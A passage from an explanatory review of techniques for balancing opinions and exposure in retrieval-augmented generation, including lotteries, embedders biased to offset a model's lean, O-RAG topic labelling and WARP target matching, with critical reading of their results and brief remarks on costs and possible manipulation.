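| Corrected lottery | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

The ordinary lottery did not significantly change women's exposure. Forced exposure more than doubled it without reducing the share of people correctly cited, while the corrected lottery reached parity but lowered that share by 25 percentage points.

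Forced exposure seems to fall short of half mainly because earlier places count for more. With the usual logarithmic discount, two women in the last two of five places would get 28% of the exposure. This shortfall matters less in RAG, where the language model receives all five biographies. Reserving places therefore looks like the better trade-off of the two, although the test had only 80 trials per method and used one language model. Doing the same for opinions would require labelling every document's position and deciding how many places each position deserves.

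### Offsetting one lean with another

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) changed the embedder instead of the ranking. In one test, six language models chose between a liberal and a conservative answer to contested political questions after reading one retrieved document. Scores could range from −1 (every answer liberal) to +1 (every answer conservative). With an ordinary embedder, five of the six systems scored between −0.25 and −0.52, and the sixth was close to zero.

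The researchers then trained a series of embedders to favour conservative documents to different degrees. The lean of the answers followed the lean of the retrieved documents in roughly a straight line:

R = s · E + L + ε

R is the lean of the answers, and E is the lean of the documents. L is the language model's lean when it has no documents, s is the model's sensitivity to the documents, and ε is everything else, such as the documents' quality.

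A neutral embedder usually didn't produce neutral answers. Mistral 7B gave balanced answers only when the documents leaned conservative by 0.53, which is about 77% conservative documents if every document takes a side. Based on a line fitted to the published figures, its answers would lean liberal by about 0.29 with neutral documents. Llama 405B needed a lean of only 0.04 to give balanced answers.

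The equation is less simple than it looks because ε can be large. Llama 405B scored −0.81 without documents, but its score on the line is close to zero with neutral ones, so ε must be about 0.77, nearly enough to cancel the model's own lean. In this test, a single retrieved document largely overrode the answer a very large model would otherwise have given, which is encouraging for any remedy that works through retrieval.

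Balance in this study is an average over many questions. Each answer takes one side, so a system can get a bias score of zero by giving liberal answers to half of the questions and conservative answers to the rest. Someone who asks a single question would not learn from the answer that there are two sides. Aiming for an equal split also ignores how many people hold each view and how good the evidence is, which would create false balance on a settled question. The right embedder differs between language models, and Kim and colleagues can choose it only by trying several on test questions. Ordinary search quality fell slightly, at worst from 0.526 to 0.481 on a standard measure.

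### Labelling opinions before anyone searches

O-RAG, a system by Agrawal and colleagues, changes the documents and keeps the retriever the same. Before indexing, a language model reads each document and lists its topics. For each topic, it records whether the writer is positive or negative, how strongly, with what emotions and on what kind of evidence. It also notes facts about the writer, such as the size of a seller's business. O-RAG then splits the document into one entry per topic and adds these labels to the entry's text. A review that praises the pool and complains about noise becomes two entries, so a search about noise can match the complaint without the praise for the pool weakening the match.

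O-RAG brought the mix of sentiment in 20 retrieved documents closer to that of the whole collection. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one mix would have to change to match the other, fell by 18% on a sellers' forum and by 24 to 48% for three hotels.

O-RAG has no target mix to explain these gains, which seem to come largely from results that stay on topic. Of the forum posts retrieved with O-RAG, 35% mentioned the topic of the question, compared with 25% from the ordinary index. In some cases, splitting also matters more than labelling. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the posts, splitting alone raised the spread of sentiment from 9.1 to 13.1, while the full system reached 11.6. With Mistral Large, splitting alone raised it from 6.5 to 7.4, and adding labels raised it further to 8.1.

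The posts O-RAG retrieved also came from fewer kinds of seller. Coverage of size categories dropped, and coverage of experience levels fell from 81% to 76%. Agrawal and colleagues found that some of the ordinary index's wider coverage came from off-topic posts. Among posts that mentioned the topic, O-RAG covered 10% more of the size categories and 32% more of the experience levels. That is a fair defence, since an off-topic post by a small seller doesn't represent small sellers' views on the question asked.

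Five colleagues of the researchers compared 48 pairs of answers without knowing which system had produced them. They chose O-RAG's answer 79% of the time when asked which better reflected a diverse range of opinions.

### Matching a target mix

WARP, the method of Thakur and colleagues, does select documents to fit a target. It works in four steps.

1. A language model labels every review in advance with its topics and, for each topic, a sentiment on the seven-step scale from −30 to +30. The target for a topic is the mix of these labels in the collection, unless the operator supplies another.
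2. An ordinary retriever returns 200 candidates.
3. WARP compares the on-topic candidates with the target. If one kind of opinion is well short of its share, it sends another search aimed at the gap, such as a request for the biggest complaints about the topic. An alternative version looks further down the original ranking for on-topic reviews and takes the strongest opinions first.
4. WARP discards the off-topic candidates and adds reviews one at a time. Each time it takes the review that brings the Wasserstein-1 distance to the target lowest, and it breaks ties by relevance.

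Suppose 60% of the hotel's reviews are at +20, 40% are at −20, and WARP has to choose five. It picks a favourable review first, because that is 16 points from the target and a complaint is 24. Adding a complaint then reduces the distance to 4, while a second favourable review would leave it at 16. The third choice is a favourable review (a distance of 2.7, against 10.7 for a complaint), and the fourth is a complaint (4, against 6 for a favourable review). The fifth choice, another favourable review, makes the selection match the target exactly.

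Step 4 needs enough on-topic reviews to choose from. For collections that lack them, Thakur and colleagues offer a blended version that keeps all 200 candidates and scores each one by

λ · relevance + (1 − λ) · (reduction in distance / current distance)

The tests of WARP used 156 queries about 26 topics in three collections: Amazon's seller forums, hotel reviews from Yelp and car reviews. The comparison included MMR and a determinantal point process, which here picks reviews whose sentiment labels are far apart but has no target. The table gives the distance for 20 documents and, in brackets, the share of them that were on topic.

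| Method | Seller forums | Hotel reviews | Car reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 10.3 (43%) | 13.6 (40%) | 13.3 (27%) |
| MMR | 10.3 (44%) | 8.7 (14%) | 9.6 (11%) |
| Sentiment spread, no target | 11.7 (41%) | 5.6 (79%) | 7.4 (69%) |
| WARP, on-topic only | 8.8 (51%) | 2.8 (94%) | 4.1 (86%) |
| WARP, blended | 5.9 (45%) | 4.0 (19%) | 3.4 (22%) |

These versions of WARP leave out the extra search in step 3. Thakur and colleagues report reductions of 43% for the forums, 80% for hotels and 69% for cars, using the version they consider suited to each collection. The extra search increased the reduction for hotels to 89%, but found no gaps to fill for cars.

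The 43% is the least secure of these figures. It comes from the blended version, while the on-topic version cut the distance on the forums by only 14%. A separate analysis, which weighted the queries differently and covered 24 of the 36 forum queries, reversed the order, with cuts of 20% for the blended version and 59% for the on-topic one. More than half of the posts the blended version chose were also off topic. On hotels the share was 81%, so a complaint about the breakfast could replace one about the pool, which would still improve the distance but wouldn't help someone who asked about the pool.

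### How much comes from filtering by topic

Much of WARP's success on hotel reviews comes from simply discarding off-topic reviews. When Thakur and colleagues did only this and kept the ordinary order, the distance fell from 13.6 to 7.4, which is 57% of the total fall to 2.8. Matching the target produced the rest, which is still a large improvement. On the seller forums, where the candidates included fewer on-topic posts, the filter alone cut the distance by only 12%.

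The choice of distance mattered much less. With the same filter and the same one-at-a-time selection, Jensen-Shannon divergence gave an error of 3.0 for hotels and 4.5 for cars, compared with 2.8 and 4.1 for Wasserstein-1. The main theoretical reason to prefer Wasserstein-1 is that it can tell a mild complaint from a strong one, but using it reduced the error by less than a tenth.

The ordinary results in these collections were therefore skewed partly because many of the retrieved reviews were off topic. An operator whose search engine already stays on topic should expect a smaller benefit from WARP than the headline figures show.

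### Do the answers improve?

Thakur and colleagues next had a language model write answers from five reviews and used a panel of five models to compare each answer with one based on the ordinary ranking. To win, an answer needed votes from at least three of the five models.

| Method | Better | Worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARP, on-topic only | 51 | 8 | 97 |
| WARP, blended | 44 | 10 | 102 |
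| Sentiment spread, no target | 54 | 7 | 95 |
| MMR | 39 | 8 | 109 |
| Random choice | 16 | 36 | 104 |

WARP's on-topic version won 86% of the decided comparisons but only a third of all 156, since most were ties. Many of the ties arose because each judge saw every pair in both orders and was counted as undecided if its verdict changed with the order. A tie can therefore reflect unreliable judges rather than equally good answers.

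The sentiment-spread method did slightly better than WARP, although it had no target. The advantage of having a target appeared only when the judges looked for proportion. When they were given the true percentages and asked which answer matched them better, they preferred WARP's answer in 34% of all comparisons and the spread method's in 26%. When they judged how many viewpoints an answer covered, the figures were 38% and 35%. An operator who wants every view to appear could use the spread method, which is simpler but needs the same sentiment labels.

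MMR performed fairly well with five documents, but with 20 it won 5 comparisons and lost 12, while the on-topic version of WARP still won 27 and lost 5. On the seller forums, however, both versions of WARP won only slightly more than half of the decided comparisons when the model had ten documents.

No people read these answers, so the test can't show whether they would give a traveller a better understanding of guests' opinions. It also omitted the obvious alternative of giving the language model the percentages that WARP had already calculated for its target. The model received only the reviews and an instruction to represent opinions proportionally.

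### Whose opinions the target reflects

In these tests, WARP's target copied the mix of opinions in the collection, so it inherited any skew in who writes reviews. Thakur and colleagues warn that matching a biased sample "can lend false authority" to a summary. A survey of guests would be a better target.

To check the labels, the researchers compared WARP's hotel results with a target based on Yelp's star ratings, which the system had never used. The distance from this target was still at least 47% lower than with ordinary ranking, so quirks of the labelling model are unlikely to explain the gain. The check doesn't address the skew in who writes reviews, because the same guests gave the star ratings.

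The tests also left out small minorities, because Thakur and colleagues chose topics on which at least 10% of opinions were in the minority. Rarer views are the most at risk of disappearing, and a method that minimises the distance can drop the rarest by design.

Reviews are also an easy case because people who rate a hotel differ mostly in how much they liked it, which a single score from −30 to +30 can express. Sentiment labels would hide some political and scientific disagreements. For example, two opponents of a tax may object for contradictory reasons, and a paper can accept a theory's predictions but reject its explanation. None of the tests of WARP or O-RAG involved a political or scientific dispute.

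### Rankers that learn from popularity

None of these studies tested a remedy on a ranker trained on clicks or citation counts, although popularity can bias such rankers most directly. Most of the retrievers matched words or used general-purpose embeddings. Chen and Choi used pages that Google had returned, but tested how other retrievers ranked the passages within those pages.

A strong popularity signal would probably make the problem harder. MMR and the last step of WARP can only rearrange the candidates they receive. If a ranker places a little-visited page about street noise 500th, a system that keeps 200 candidates drops the page before either method runs. Another search for complaints might find it, unless the same signal lowers its rank again.

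A lottery that occasionally put unseen documents on an ordinary results page could give the ranker data on whether people want them, which rearranging results can't do. This would help good pages that had been overlooked, but it would do less for a view that most people see and choose not to click on.

### Costs and openings for manipulation

Selecting the documents takes little time. WARP's selection step took less than 0.31 seconds for 99% of queries, and a lottery is about as fast as sorting. But DIVERGE needs a new search and several language model calls for each viewpoint, and a retrained embedder must reprocess every document in the collection before it can be used.

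Labelling is quick for an operator with a modest collection. Thakur and colleagues labelled about 8,000 forum posts in under four minutes by running 150 processes at once. But a web search service would have to either label billions of pages on every topic people might ask about, or label the candidates while the user waits.

WARP tolerates random labelling errors well. On hotel reviews, it still beat ordinary ranking with half of the labels corrupted, and a target estimated from 50 reviews per topic kept 74 to 98% of the improvement. Consistent errors are more dangerous. A model that always reads sarcasm as praise shifts the target and the selected reviews in the same direction, so the distance between them stays small.

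None of these studies tested deliberate manipulation, but when a target is based on the collection, anyone who can post to the collection can change the answer. If a rival hotel added 500 fake complaints to the 1,000 reviews, complaints would rise from 40% to 60% and take three of the five places. With an ordinary ranking, the fakes would first have to outrank the genuine reviews. The version of WARP's extra search that takes the strongest opinions first would also favour the most extreme fakes. Removing near-copies and limiting how often one account can post would help, as they do on ordinary review sites.

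Operators could also misuse these methods. Kim and colleagues offset the bias of a 405-billion-parameter language model by training a 109-million-parameter embedder, and the same technique could bias a neutral system. Users would find the bias hard to notice because every citation would still lead to a real document.

Thakur and colleagues recommend a safety filter that removes harmful opinions from both the candidates and the target. WARP can then score a perfect match while leaving out a view altogether. Checking whether the operator had filtered too much would require the mix of opinions from before the filter.
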